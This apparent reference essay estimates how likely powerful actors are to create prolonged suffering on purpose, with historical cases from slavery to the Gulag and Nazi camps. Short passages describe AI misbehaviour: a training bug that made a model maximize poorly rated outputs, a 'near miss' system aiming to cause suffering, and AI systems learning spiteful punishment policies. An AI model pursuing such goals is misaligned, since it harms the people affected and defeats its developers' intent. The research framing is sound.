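# Estimating the likelihood that powerful actors would deliberately create prolonged suffering

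## What exactly is being estimated

Governments, armed movements and private owners have kept large numbers of people in severe suffering for years, and some intended the suffering. Researchers who study humanity's long-term prospects ask how likely a powerful actor (a state, ruler, movement or conceivably an AI system) is to create such suffering on purpose again, and whether the next case could be larger or last longer than any so far.

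People who ask this question want a number, even a rough one, because a small chance of very great suffering can matter as much to a decision as the certainty of less. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a million people will suffer for ten years. The expected suffering is 1,000 person-years (1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × 10), the same as if 1,000 people were certain to suffer for one year. Anyone who weighs outcomes by expected suffering should therefore care equally about preventing either. If the chance were one in a trillion, the first risk would barely matter by comparison. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, list three conditions a risk must meet to be worth working on: the outcome must be severe enough, it must have "some reasonable probability", and somebody must be able to make it less likely or less bad. Few people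 would dispute the severity here, but the probability is much harder to establish.

### Suffering risks and their three kinds

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of much more suffering than all that has occurred on Earth so far. This is close to Sotala and Gloor's wording, but other definitions set slightly different thresholds. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude more than current suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) uses "cosmically significant amounts", measured against the scale of the long-term future as a whole. Under that definition, the same catastrophe could count as an s-risk if the future turns out small but not if it turns out vast. A comparison with past suffering is easier to use in forecasting because the total, though poorly known, does not depend on expectations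 about the future.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing something else. His example is factory farming, where the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products involves miserable conditions, even if no farmer wants them. He adds that farming at its present size is too small to be an s-risk itself. Agential suffering is suffering that an agent intends, as when a ruler who hates a religious minority sets out to hurt its members as badly as possible. Natural suffering arises without any agent. Wild animals starve, fall ill and get eaten, and if such life were common on many planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. If people carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental.

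A real institution can fall on both sides of these lines. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the suffering in slavery as mostly incidental, because slaveholders wanted labour and gave the victims' suffering no moral weight, but it makes an exception for corporal punishment. An overseer who whips a slave intends the pain, even if his only goal is more work. The Center also classes suffering as agential when AI systems create it as a tactic in a conflict, even though none of them values it. "Deliberate" therefore has to cover both instrumental cruelty, in which suffering is a means to something else, and terminal cruelty, in which an actor wants suffering for its own sake. It excludes suffering that an actor foresees but only tolerates.

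It is still unclear how much of the total danger is deliberate. Baumann judges natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds, but does not say which kind accounts for most expected suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) argues that intended harm will plausibly come to dominate. Its reasoning is that deaths from infection and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800 as technology gave people more control over their surroundings, and that a civilization with far more control would get the outcomes its powerful members want, with less left to nature and accident.

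The argument has a gap, because more control also lets people who are indifferent to suffering pursue their other aims at greater scale. For example, the Center's own figures show that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Sotala and Gloor cite a partial reply from West, who holds that people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and would drop factory farming if meat grown from cells became cheaper. Incidental suffering and some instrumental cruelty may disappear when a more efficient method becomes available, but terminal cruelty would not, because the suffering is the actor's goal. This is a decent reason to study deliberate suffering separately, though it doesn't show that deliberate suffering is the larger share.

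### Where the question came from

The literature is young and small. Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote an essay on risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, in 2016, and the Center on Long-Term Risk still quotes its definition of the term. A year later, Sotala and Gloor wrote about the role in these risks of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Most of their scenarios involve an indifferent AI, which might build worker programs that feel pain because pain makes them efficient, or run simulations detailed enough to contain suffering minds. One short section covers deliberate cruelty, with examples including Roman gladiator fights and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders punished dissenters with what amounted to torture.

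Baumann then gave intended suffering its own category in his typology. He thought the most relevant motives were sadism, hatred between groups, and retributivism, the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. He described his scenarios as informed guesses and warned that unknown scenarios might matter more than all of his combined.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) consider what someone like Hitler, Stalin or Mao might do with much better technology. They describe these leaders' personalities as narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. The worst case they describe is permanent rule by a sadistic dictator. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as great-power war and failing institutions, "fairly weak".

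In a shorter post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus added ideological fanaticism to malevolence as a source of deliberate suffering. A sadist enjoys hurting people, but a fanatic may believe that hurting them is right, and may think everyone outside his creed deserves it. The long 2026 essay develops that idea with counts of past atrocities and a survey of attitudes to punishment.

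Althaus, Gloor and Baumann wrote or co-wrote nearly all of this work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Some of the claims also seem to conflict. Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are about as probable as human extinction, while the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks "the worst s-risks seem much less likely". These could both be true, because the first claim covers every route to astronomical suffering, including those that arise from indifference, and the second concerns only the most extreme outcomes. Readers can't tell whether the two conflict without knowing which event each probability refers to.

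### Three target events

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If someone with good judgment holds a credence of 5% in each of a hundred unrelated events, about five of them should happen. A base rate is how often an event occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the current one. The choice of class can change the estimate a great deal. In an invented example, 4 out of 200 governments ran a torture camp in some decade, so the base rate is 2% per government. If all four were among the 40 dictatorships, a forecaster assessing a dictatorship would use 10%.

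"Deliberate prolonged suffering" has no single probability, because the phrase covers anything from suffering in one prison to suffering across a galaxy. The table splits it into three events.

| Event | Definition | Smallest total that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | An institution keeps at least 1,000 people for at least a year in conditions intended to make them suffer | 1,000 person-years |
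| Level 2 | The same, with at least a million people for at least ten years | 10 million person-years |
| Level 3 | Deliberate suffering exceeds all the suffering that has occurred on Earth, with no foreseeable end | Unknown |

We set these thresholds for this reference, and nothing important depends on the exact numbers. The counts refer to people in the institution at any one time, so a camp that replaces prisoners who die or leave still qualifies.

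North Korea shows how the definitions apply to a real case. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a network of political prison camps where forced labour, torture and summary executions are standard practice. If those camps hold at least 1,000 people, which hardly anyone doubts, they amount to a Level 1 event. The paper also describes most of the country's 26 million inhabitants as living in misery, with nearly half malnourished, under a regime that dates from 1948. That is well past Level 2 in numbers and duration, but whether it counts as a Level 2 event depends on how much of the hunger and fear the government intends and how much it simply accepts in order to stay in power. The transatlantic slave trade raises the same difficulty. Traders shipped close to 12 million Africans into slavery, according to a figure Sotala and Gloor cite, but the Center's classification would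 make most of the resulting suffering incidental.

The threshold for Level 3 lies above everything that has happened so far, so its past frequency is zero by construction. A forecaster learns very little from that zero, and a Level 3 estimate has to be a credence based on other evidence. Baumann notes more generally that unprecedented scenarios offer no clear feedback, so a conventional evidence-based approach does not straightforwardly apply.

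The levels differ so much in size that a forecaster who is confident about Level 1 can infer little about Level 3. Level 2 is 10,000 times the size of Level 1. For Level 3, suppose for illustration that 100 billion people have lived and that each spent one year in severe suffering. The human total is then 100 billion person-years, which is 10,000 times the size of Level 2 and 100 million times the size of Level 1.

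Every Level 2 event includes a Level 1 event, so it is inconsistent to give Level 2 a higher credence than Level 1 over the same period. The same is true of Level 3 relative to Level 2 if the victims are people and the suffering has already lasted ten years, but it may not hold if the Level 3 victims are not people.

### What else a forecast has to fix

A probability without a time horizon means little. If an event had a constant 0.1% chance of happening each year (again an invented figure), its probability would be about 1% over a decade, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The forecaster also has to say whether the event must finish within the period or only begin in it. For example, a camp system that opens in 2095 cannot reach the ten years required for Level 2 by 2100.

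The estimate depends on which actors count as powerful. Althaus and Baumann have in mind political leaders, heads of notable companies and the inner circle of an autocratic state. For each of the three levels, an actor is powerful enough if it can hold the specified number of victims for the specified time despite outside interference, which rules out the lone torturer and probably most cults. The estimate also depends on whether the question concerns one given actor or any actor. If each of 200 governments had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing some event in a decade, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%.

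AI systems make it harder to say who is acting. If a dictator used an obedient AI to run his prisons, the dictator would be the actor and the AI a tool. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a different case, a "near miss", in which developers try to give a system the goal of reducing suffering but an error in training reverses the goal. It cites a harmless precedent at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximize them. The developers in a near miss intend no harm, but the Center classes the outcome as agential because the system itself would be aiming to cause suffering. Someone who requires a human intention will therefore give a lower estimate for Level 3 than someone who follows the Center.

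The forecast depends on who counts as a victim. Levels 1 and 2 count only people, while Level 3 also counts animals and, if they are possible, digital minds, which are conscious beings that run on computers. The Center calls digital minds' capacity to suffer philosophically controversial. Many Level 3 scenarios depend on that capacity, because computers could hold far more minds than a planet can feed. A forecaster who thinks digital suffering is impossible must exclude those scenarios.

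Counting animals also raises the threshold for Level 3. If each of the 70 billion land animals killed every year suffers severely for one month (an illustrative guess), farming adds nearly 6 billion animal-years of severe suffering annually and exceeds the invented human total above in less than twenty years. Including wild animals over hundreds of millions of years would raise the threshold much further. A forecaster who counts animals and digital minds therefore has more routes to Level 3 to consider, but also a higher threshold.

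Finally, the estimate needs a standard for judging whether the event has happened. Regimes hide their camps and deny what they are for, so the perpetrators' account can't settle the question. A workable standard is what a panel of historians would conclude with full access to the archives and the survivors. As evidence of intent, the panel could look for explicit orders, and for harsh conditions that the institution maintained when milder ones would have served its declared purpose equally well.

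Even this standard may be impossible to meet at Level 3. In Althaus and Baumann's scenario of a permanent global dictator, nobody is left who could restrain him or, presumably, safely publish a finding. As long as no Level 3 event occurs, it is also hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones, because a person who gave it 1% and a person who gave it 0.001% will have almost the same record of accuracy.

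## When cruelty is a means and when it is the aim

Historians who establish that a regime meant its prisoners to suffer still have to find out why. An actor can relate to the suffering it causes in four ways.

| Relation | Example | Would the actor still inflict the suffering if he could get everything else he wanted without it? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by-product | A mine owner lets workers fall ill because ventilation costs money | No | A harmless method that costs no more |
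| Means | An interrogator hurts a prisoner to get a name | No | Another way to get the name |
| Deserved punishment | A judge wants a murderer to suffer because he killed | Yes, while he thinks the victim guilty | A change of mind about guilt or desert |
| End in itself | A guard torments prisoners because he enjoys it | Yes | Loss of the wish or of the power |

The main test is the question in the third column: would the actor accept a way to get the ore or the name just as easily without causing anyone pain? An actor who would accept is using the suffering or putting up with it, while one who would refuse wants the suffering for its own sake, which is terminal cruelty.

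Suffering is a means if the actor's plan depends on the victims feeling it, and a by-product if the plan would work just as well without it. A mine would yield as much ore if its victims could feel nothing, but an interrogator who relies on pain would learn nothing. An actor who inflicts suffering only as deserved punishment, and not as an end in itself, will stop on learning that the victim is innocent.

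Real motives are mixed, so the test often has to measure how much an actor would give up to make others suffer. A commandant might want timber from his prisoners and also want them to suffer. He might accept a painless system that produced twice as much timber, but reject one that produced the same amount. A wish that weak changes little while cruelty requires him to give up other things he wants, but it could decide how he runs the camp if he had to give up almost nothing.

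The effect on a forecast depends on how much of the cruelty is instrumental and can fade when an easier means appears. Suppose 100 institutions torment people, 90 as a means and 10 as an end, and a new technology removes the reason for 80% of the instrumental cases. Then 28 institutions still torment people, 18 as a means and 10 as an end. A forecaster who had assumed all 100 cases were instrumental would have predicted 20. The share of cases in which cruelty is the aim also rises from a tenth to more than a third.

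Althaus and his co-authors rely on this point in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, where they count only intentional killings among the worst atrocities since 1800, on the grounds that intentional deaths best reveal terminal preferences, which best predict future harm. But intentional killing doesn't always reveal a terminal preference, since people also kill on purpose for money or land. Their table of ten cases includes Leopold's Congo, where they name greed as the main driver.

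### Torture in the courts of continental Europe

From the middle of the thirteenth century to the middle of the eighteenth, courts on the European continent tortured suspects as a routine part of criminal procedure. Langbein (1978), in *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, traces the practice to a rule of evidence. After the Church ended trial by ordeal in 1215, jurists wanted human judges to reach the certainty that people had attributed to God, so they let a court convict someone of a serious crime only if two unimpeachable eyewitnesses testified or the accused confessed.

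A court could never convict a suspect on circumstantial evidence alone. If officers found him with the bloody dagger and the stolen goods, but nobody had seen the blow, the court could still torture him into confessing. The dagger and the goods each counted as a quarter proof, and together they made the "half proof" that the law required before torture.

These rules make sense only if the pain was a means. The law forbade the magistrate to suggest answers. He had to draw out details that an innocent person couldn't know and then check them, for instance by sending somebody to dig where the suspect said he had buried the dagger. A suspect who held out was supposed to go free unless new evidence turned up. Practice was often worse than the rules, and a suspect who withdrew his confession could find himself back in the torture chamber. Still, a court that wanted suffering for its own sake would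 have had little reason to write such limits.

Judicial torture was an unreliable way to find the truth, because pain tests endurance rather than truthfulness. Critics had pointed this out since the Middle Ages. Langbein thinks the courts kept using it because the two-witness rule left them no tolerable alternative. An actor can therefore use a cruel method, knowing that it works badly, without wanting the cruelty.

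The arrival of an alternative to torture is about as close to a test as history offers. In a book published a year earlier, Langbein argued that torture had been in decline in the major European countries since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, long before the abolitions usually credited to Beccaria and Voltaire. Courts had begun to sentence people to forced labour, transportation and prison, lesser penalties that required convincing evidence but not a confession. Torture stayed legal, but in many cases judges no longer needed it. If Langbein is right, instrumental cruelty faded as predicted, though it took generations and forced labour, one of the replacements, also caused suffering.

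### Primo Levi and Franz Stangl

The Italian writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, thought that much Nazi cruelty served no practical purpose, and he called it "useless violence". In an interview with Risa Sodi for Partisan Review (1987), he contrasted it with two killings that had a use. Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, murders an old moneylender for money and has no wish for her to suffer. The Red Brigades, the militants who killed the Italian politician Aldo Moro, had a political plan. Levi's example of useless violence was the deportation of ninety-year-olds from a Jewish nursing home in Venice, whom the Nazis put on trains to the camps when they could have killed them on the spot.

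Levi was less sure of this case than his phrase suggests. He allowed that the men might have deported everyone out of "pure stupidity", because that was the order. Treating all Jews alike also saved officials the trouble of making exceptions, and killing the old people in Venice would have needed willing killers in a city full of witnesses. So the deportation is weak evidence of a plan to cause suffering, even if Levi was right that the guards took malicious pleasure in it.

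Auschwitz itself provides better evidence. According to The Nation's *Without Respite*, the Germans there were concentrating more on slave labour than on killing by 1944, but the blows and curses for no reason did not let up. Beaten people work worse, so this violence hindered the labour the Germans were now prioritising.

Levi also thought that many Nazis were motivated by a sense of duty to be cruel to Jews, like the duty Dante feels toward the damned in the *Inferno*. Dante promises to clear the ice from a damned soul's eyes, then breaks his word and calls his rudeness courtesy. Nazis who felt this way would have seen the suffering as deserved punishment. Someone who is cruel out of duty doesn't need to enjoy it, so he may continue after someone who did it for pleasure would have got bored.

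Franz Stangl, who commanded the Treblinka death camp, gave an explanation that would make much of this cruelty a means after all. The journalist Gitta Sereny asked him why the Nazis had humiliated people they were going to kill anyway. In the passage of her 1974 book that Calvin Seminary reproduces, he replied, "To condition those who actually had to carry out the policies." He meant that degrading the victims made it possible for the killers to kill them.

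The difficulty Stangl described was real. Robert Jay Lifton reports in *The Nazi Doctors* that Nazi documents repeatedly mention the psychological problems of the troops who shot Jews face to face in Eastern Europe, and that gas helped by putting distance between killers and victims. But this also counts against Stangl's explanation. If distance eased the killers' minds, it could have replaced humiliation, yet guards at Treblinka still used whips even though the camp had gas chambers.

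Stangl is also a doubtful witness. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *A Commandant's View*, he spoke to Sereny in prison while he waited for the result of his appeal, and Yad Vashem notes that he presented himself as a man controlled by circumstances and superiors. The claim that the cruelty had a function suits that defence, but it could still be true of part of what happened. Some of the treatment on Sereny's list also had plainer uses, since panic kept the new arrivals moving and searches turned up valuables.

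### Deterrence, revenge and spite

Some punishments deter only if they are far out of proportion to the offence. A penalty deters a calculating thief if its harm to him, multiplied by the chance of capture, is greater than what he stands to gain. With a 1% chance of capture, the harm has to be more than 100 times the gain. So to judge whether cruelty is the aim, we should compare the suffering with what the purpose requires, not with the offence.

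The test still gives different predictions here. If better policing raised the chance of capture to 50%, a ruler who wanted only deterrence could cut the penalty to a little over twice the gain, but a retributivist would see no reason to. The ruler seeking deterrence would also accept a fake punishment if everyone believed it was real. In *Understanding Sadism*, Buhler (2025) classifies the public tortures of medieval Europe and ancient Rome as tribal or retributive sadism. That may be right, but public punishment also frightens onlookers, and Buhler does not separate sadism from deterrence as a motive.

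Deterrence is probably the main exception to the rule that instrumental cruelty fades. A master wants a slave's work, so a machine can replace the slave. A ruler who governs by terror wants people to fear suffering, and it is hard to maintain that fear for decades without ever carrying out the threat.

Individuals don't seem to base punishment on how well it deters. Buhler quotes a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, who found that people setting a penalty focus more on whether it fits the offense than on whether it prevents future ones. In economic games, people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. When asked to justify their revenge, they cite deterrence, but the reviewers suspect that they come up with this reason afterwards. This suggests that a desire to punish can evolve because it deters, yet still motivate people when punishment would deter no one,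 though it tells us little about how states set penalties.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives a hypothetical toy example of how something similar might happen in AI systems. Several systems learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment for anyone who cheats. As long as nobody cheats, no punishment takes place, so nothing in the training discourages its harshness. The systems might then carry the policy, or a simple desire to hurt cheats, into a world where somebody does cheat.

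Spite can be defined as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want, and sadism as an intrinsic preference that others suffer. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler explains that the sadist cares about what the victim feels, while the spiteful agent cares about whether the victim gets his way. A spiteful person could be satisfied by wrecking a rival's life's work after the rival had died, but a sadist would get nothing from it. Many cases involve both motives, as when somebody makes a show of eating meat because it upsets a vegetarian. Psychologists sometimes use "spite" differently, to mean hurting an opponent even when this also harms oneself, as in Washington State University's *Spite raised to a new scale*.

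For the three target events, sadism looks like a more direct danger than spite. According to Macé and colleagues, spite makes destructive conflict more likely because a spiteful side minds the damage less and gains more from the other side's loss. But after winning, a spiteful side might be content to kill or dispossess its enemies, whereas a sadist needs living victims. Buhler adds that some spite may be useful because it discourages bullies. Macé and colleagues class revenge as a kind of spite, while Buhler counts it as sadism when the avenger wants the wrongdoer to suffer.

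### The inference from excess

The general form of Levi's argument about Venice is that the suffering exceeded what the purpose required, so the actor wanted some of it for its own sake. This inference needs additional premises.

1. The actor had a purpose, and some limited amount of suffering (perhaps none) would have achieved it.
2. The victims suffered more than that.
3. The actor knew that less would do and could have arranged it at no extra cost.
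4. Somebody chose the extra suffering, as opposed to failing to notice or prevent it.
5. The extra suffering served no other purpose.
6. The person who chose it is the actor whose aims are in question.

If all six hold, the conclusion follows. Historians can often establish that the actor had a purpose and went beyond it. Knowledge, choice and the absence of other purposes are much harder to show, and each of the usual rival explanations contradicts one of them.

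Officials may be wrong about what works. A prison governor who believes that only terror keeps prisoners quiet will cause a great deal of pointless pain, but his cruelty is still instrumental, because he would stop if somebody convinced him that mild treatment worked as well.

Brutalisation, the loss of sympathy in people who see or commit violence every day, can lead to excess through carelessness, because the guard has stopped noticing what he does to people. Buhler suggests that repeated exposure can also teach people to enjoy suffering, in which case brutalisation is the source of the guard's terminal cruelty and not an alternative explanation. Obedience alone explains less. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, ordinary people followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, but they were clearly concerned about the victim. Russell lists this concern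 among the differences scholars have found between the experiments and the Holocaust.

Cruelty can also serve as a display of loyalty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatical movements as ones in which members compete to express ever more extreme views and punish the slightest dissent. Some members are true believers, while others conform or see an opportunity. A guard in such a movement may be cruel because mildness would look like doubt. Each display has to outdo the last, so no fixed amount of cruelty is enough, and the suffering can grow very large even though few of those involved want it for its own sake.

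Cruelty by unsupervised guards can be mistaken for the government's aim. Bauman (1989) quotes the sociologist Everett Hughes, who asked two questions about the "dirty work" of the Nazi government: who carries it out, and under what circumstances other "good" people allow it. A guard may torment prisoners for fun under a government that wants only their labour. Cruelty is then the guard's aim, but only a by-product of the government's. A forecast about powerful actors should give more weight to the government's aims. But a government that could easily replace such guards and never does is at least partly responsible for their cruelty.

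Because all these explanations also predict excess, excess alone should raise a forecaster's estimate only a little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of cruel institutions have a terminal aim, that 90% of those show obvious excess, and that 45% of the others do too. Then about 18% of the institutions with excess have a terminal aim (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.405)). Now suppose the forecaster also finds evidence that is twelve times as common in institutions with a terminal aim as in the rest. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the institution's aim, the probability rises to about 73%.

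### Evidence that would decide

Whether an act legally counts as torture can also depend on why someone inflicted the suffering. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering "for such purposes as" obtaining information or a confession, punishment, intimidation or coercion, or for any reason based on discrimination. The definition, which the Association for the Prevention of Torture sets out, also requires that a public official be involved and excludes suffering that comes only from lawful sanctions.

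This definition draws a different line from the one a forecaster needs. It excludes suffering that is a by-product, groups suffering used as a means with punishment the torturer thinks deserved, and may not cover suffering as an end in itself. The Case Matrix Network's digest of what proves torture in international criminal law lists evidence of "inflicting suffering without purpose" as insufficient. A guard who hurts people only because he enjoys it might therefore fall outside the definition, unless he picks his victims by group. The International Criminal Court's statute avoids this problem by not requiring a purpose for torture as a crime against humanity. Hathaway, Nowlan and Spiegel discuss the opposite error in now-discredited US memos, which held that pain must be the torturer's "precise objective". Read literally, that would excuse an interrogator who wanted only the answer.

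The lawyers' method is more useful here than their definition. REDRESS's *Training Module 02 The UN Convention Against Torture* (2024) explains that a court can infer the torturer's purpose from the circumstances, so it does not have to look into private motives. According to the Case Matrix Network, the forbidden purpose does not have to be the only or the main one. A historian wants to know the motive, but has to start from the same kind of evidence.

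Orders are the best evidence for testing whether unsupervised guards were responsible for the extra suffering. If superiors demanded or rewarded it, the institution chose it, and if they forbade it and punished offenders, it probably didn't. Refusals are informative too. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, Goldhagen describes an officer who had led his men in slaughtering tens of thousands of Jews, but refused an order to sign a declaration because the suggestion that they might steal food from Poles offended his honour. It is hard to believe that he killed only because he could not refuse, although refusing to sign a paper may have been far safer than refusing to kill.

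If a camp's budget shows that it used scarce guards or gave up production to make prisoners more miserable, someone wanted the misery enough to sacrifice resources for it. They may still have wanted it only as a deterrent or a display of loyalty. Starvation rations are weaker evidence that anyone wanted prisoners to suffer, because an owner who was indifferent to them would also save on food.

Secrecy is harder to interpret as evidence of motive. A punishment can't deter people who never hear about it, so complete secrecy is evidence against deterrence as the motive. But regimes also hide cruelty because they fear outrage, whatever their aim was. And partial secrecy may frighten people more than full disclosure. In The New Republic's *Interview with Primo Levi on Survival in Auschwitz*, Levi says that the Nazis did not want to hide the camps completely from the German people, because "an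 atmosphere of undefined terror" was one of their aims.

The most informative evidence is what people do once the practical purpose of cruelty is gone, for example when the prisoner has confessed or the war is over. Instrumental cruelty should then stop, allowing for some inertia, and cruelty meant to display loyalty should stop when the audience leaves. Buhler adds that a sadist will want to witness the suffering or otherwise be certain that it happened. If the cruelty continues in private, against the interests of the people who commit it, mistaken beliefs and loyalty become poor explanations. The violence at Auschwitz in 1944 fits this pattern better than the deportation from Venice does. Even so, it is clearer evidence of what the guards wanted than of what their superiors wanted, and some guards may have believed that beatings made prisoners work harder.

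## Institutions that made people suffer for years

Evidence of intent and figures on how many people were held are much better for some cruel institutions than for others. The table covers eight, from slavery in the Americas to solitary confinement in the United States today. All eight are notorious for their severity, so they can show how large and long-lasting such suffering has been, but not how often it happens. Estimating that would also require counting the governments that built no such institutions.

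| Institution | Years | People held at one time | Typical time per person | Official purpose | What ended it | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in the Americas | c. 1500–1888 | Up to 4 million in the United States alone | Life | Labour | Reform, civil war, one successful revolt | 2, if the suffering was intended |
| Soviet Gulag | 1930–1960 | Up to 2.5 million | About 2 years | Punishment and labour | Stalin's death, then reform | 2, if the suffering was intended |
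| Nazi concentration camps | 1933–1945 | 3,500 (1935) to 714,000 (1945) | Weeks to a few years | "Protective custody", later also labour | Military defeat | 1 |
| Tuol Sleng, Cambodia | 1975–1979 | 750 to 1,500 | 2–3 months | Interrogation | Military defeat | 1, narrowly |
| Pitești, Romania | 1949–1951 | Probably a few hundred | Months | Re-education | The authorities stopped it | None |
| North Korean political prison camps | Late 1950s to now | 80,000 to 200,000 | Years to life | None admitted | Still running | 1 |
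| Syrian detention under the Assads | 1970–2024 | Thousands, then tens of thousands or more after 2011 | Months to years | State security | Armed overthrow | 1 |
| Long-term solitary confinement, United States | 1980s to now | 41,000 to 122,000 | Weeks to years | Safety and discipline | Still running | 1, if the suffering was intended |

Some ranges reflect disagreement between historians, while others reflect different definitions or growth over time. In the last column, Level 1 means at least 1,000 people for a year, and Level 2 means at least a million people for ten years.

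### Slavery in the Americas

According to the Slave Voyages database, traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships bound across the Atlantic, and about 10.7 million survived the crossing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a death toll of more than 15 million for the Atlantic slave trade. That is more people than the ships carried, so it must include others, such as captives who died on the way to the African coast.

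Slavery lasted for life, and children inherited it from their mothers. The United States census counted about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. The census figures imply roughly 120 million person-years of slavery between 1810 and 1860. That is twelve times the Level 2 minimum, and it excludes slavery in other countries and the much longer period before 1810.

Lawmakers allowed deliberate cruelty to slaves. In 1669 Virginia's assembly declared that a master who killed a resisting slave while punishing him had committed no felony. Planters' records give some idea of how often they punished slaves. Bennet Barrow, who owned a cotton plantation in Louisiana, recorded 160 whippings in about two years. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reported this as 0.7 whippings per worker per year, which makes whipping sound occasional. The historian Herbert Gutman replied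 that it came to one whipping every four or five days, often enough to keep everyone on the plantation aware of the threat.

Whether slavery was a Level 2 event depends on which of these descriptions is more accurate. On one reading, which is close to the Center on Long-Term Risk's, planters intended only the punishments, and hunger, exhaustion and early death were by-products. The count would then include only the people being punished at any one time, which would be well under a million.

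On the other reading, fear was what made people work without wages, so the planter's plan depended on all of his slaves feeling it. Edward Baptist argues that rising quotas, enforced by torture, explain why the average slave picked about four times as much cotton per day in 1862 as in 1801. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who measured the increase, attribute it mainly to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Better seeds probably do explain much of the increase, but they don't explain why slaves picked cotton at all, and most planters had little to offer them except relief from punishment. This second reading therefore seems to fit plantation labour better, and on it slavery far exceeded the threshold for Level 2.

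### The Gulag

The Gulag was a network of Soviet labour camps and colonies for ordinary criminals as well as political prisoners. Before the archives opened, estimates of its size differed by many millions. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) used secret police records to narrow the range. It reported about 2.5 million people in camps and colonies in 1952, for example, where the historian Robert Conquest had estimated 12 million.

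The camps and colonies together held more than a million people at all times from 1936 to 1953, which is long enough for Level 2. In January 1940, 57% of camp inmates were serving sentences of up to five years, 42% were serving five to ten years, and 1% were serving more than ten. Many left early. St Antony's College's *The Gulag Doctors* puts the number of people who passed through between 1930 and 1953 at 18 million. The archival counts imply an average population of about 1.5 million over those 24 years, or 36 million person-years, an average of about two years per prisoner.

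Getty and colleagues reported that 20–40% of Gulag inmates were released in any given year. Ellman (2002) puts total releases for 1934–52 at 5.4 million and attributes the peaks of 1941 and 1942 mainly to transfers to the army. The army often put these men in punitive units with very heavy casualties, so release did not always mean safety. The records show 1,053,829 deaths in the camps from 1934 to 1953, or about one for every five releases.

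The Gulag's official death toll is too low, because the camps often released people who were about to die. Anne Applebaum, quoted by the Hoover Institution, found evidence of this in both archives and memoirs. Nobody knows how many such deaths there were. The usual estimate for camps and colonies together is around 1.6 million, but the historian Golfo Alexopoulos argues for at least six million, counting people who died soon after they left. In part of her argument, she seems to mistake transfers between camps for releases of dying prisoners, so six million is probably much too high.

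Alexopoulos also revives Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's view that the camps were meant to destroy their inmates. *The Gulag Doctors*, in the London Review of Books, reports from her work that in 1940 the authorities classed about 40% of convicts as invalids or unfit for heavy labour. It is hard to see why a government that wanted only labour would hold so many people who couldn't do it.

A good deal of evidence also points against a plan of destruction. By 1939 the Gulag employed 10,000 doctors, nurses and paramedics, about 40% of them prisoners. Some commandants telegraphed Moscow in early 1938 to ask for more workers, probably because they had production targets to meet. The camps didn't have enough food or shelter for the prisoners who arrived in the mass arrests of 1937–38, and Getty and colleagues describe much of the process as confusion at the top combined with local excess. More than half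 of the recorded camp deaths came in 1941–43, when much of the Soviet population was also short of food.

A government can intend suffering without intending death. The Gulag tied rations to output, so a prisoner who missed his quota got less to eat. This motivates prisoners only if they feel hungry, so some of their hunger was a deliberate means of making them work. The extra hunger of the war years was presumably a by-product of shortages, since the state would have fed its workers better if it had had the food. In 1948 the police also opened special camps for political prisoners, with locked barracks, numbers on clothing and as few as two letters a year. Those rules did not help production. A forecaster would call the Gulag a Level 1 event if they counted only the special camps, which held roughly 200,000 people, and Level 2 if they counted everyone on the ration scale.

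Stalin's character does not establish whether he meant the labor camps to cause suffering. Althaus and Baumann cite his detailed instructions on how to torture particular victims, but these are better evidence about interrogations than about what he wanted from the millions of prisoners forced to log and mine.

### The Nazi concentration camps

Written orders make it much easier to establish intent in the Nazi camps. In October 1933, Theodor Eicke, the commandant of Dachau, issued a disciplinary code in which he prescribed flogging and told guards that tolerance meant weakness. So at least some of the violence at Dachau was official policy. Eicke soon took charge of the whole camp system and spread these rules to the other camps.

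The Nazi concentration camp system was small at first. The SS, which ran it, held about 3,500 people in 1935 and 21,000 just before the war. It released many of these prisoners. Most of the roughly 26,000 Jewish men it seized after the pogrom of November 1938 were freed within weeks or months, often on condition that they emigrate. In January 1945 the camps held 714,000 people, most of whom had arrived in the previous year or two.

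In his history of the Nazi concentration camps, Nikolaus Wachsmann estimates that 2.3 million people entered them and more than 1.7 million died. The dead include about 870,000 Jews whom the SS murdered at Auschwitz. Because they were killed on arrival, they add little to a count of prolonged suffering in the camps. For the same reason, the figures exclude Treblinka and the other camps built almost entirely for killing.

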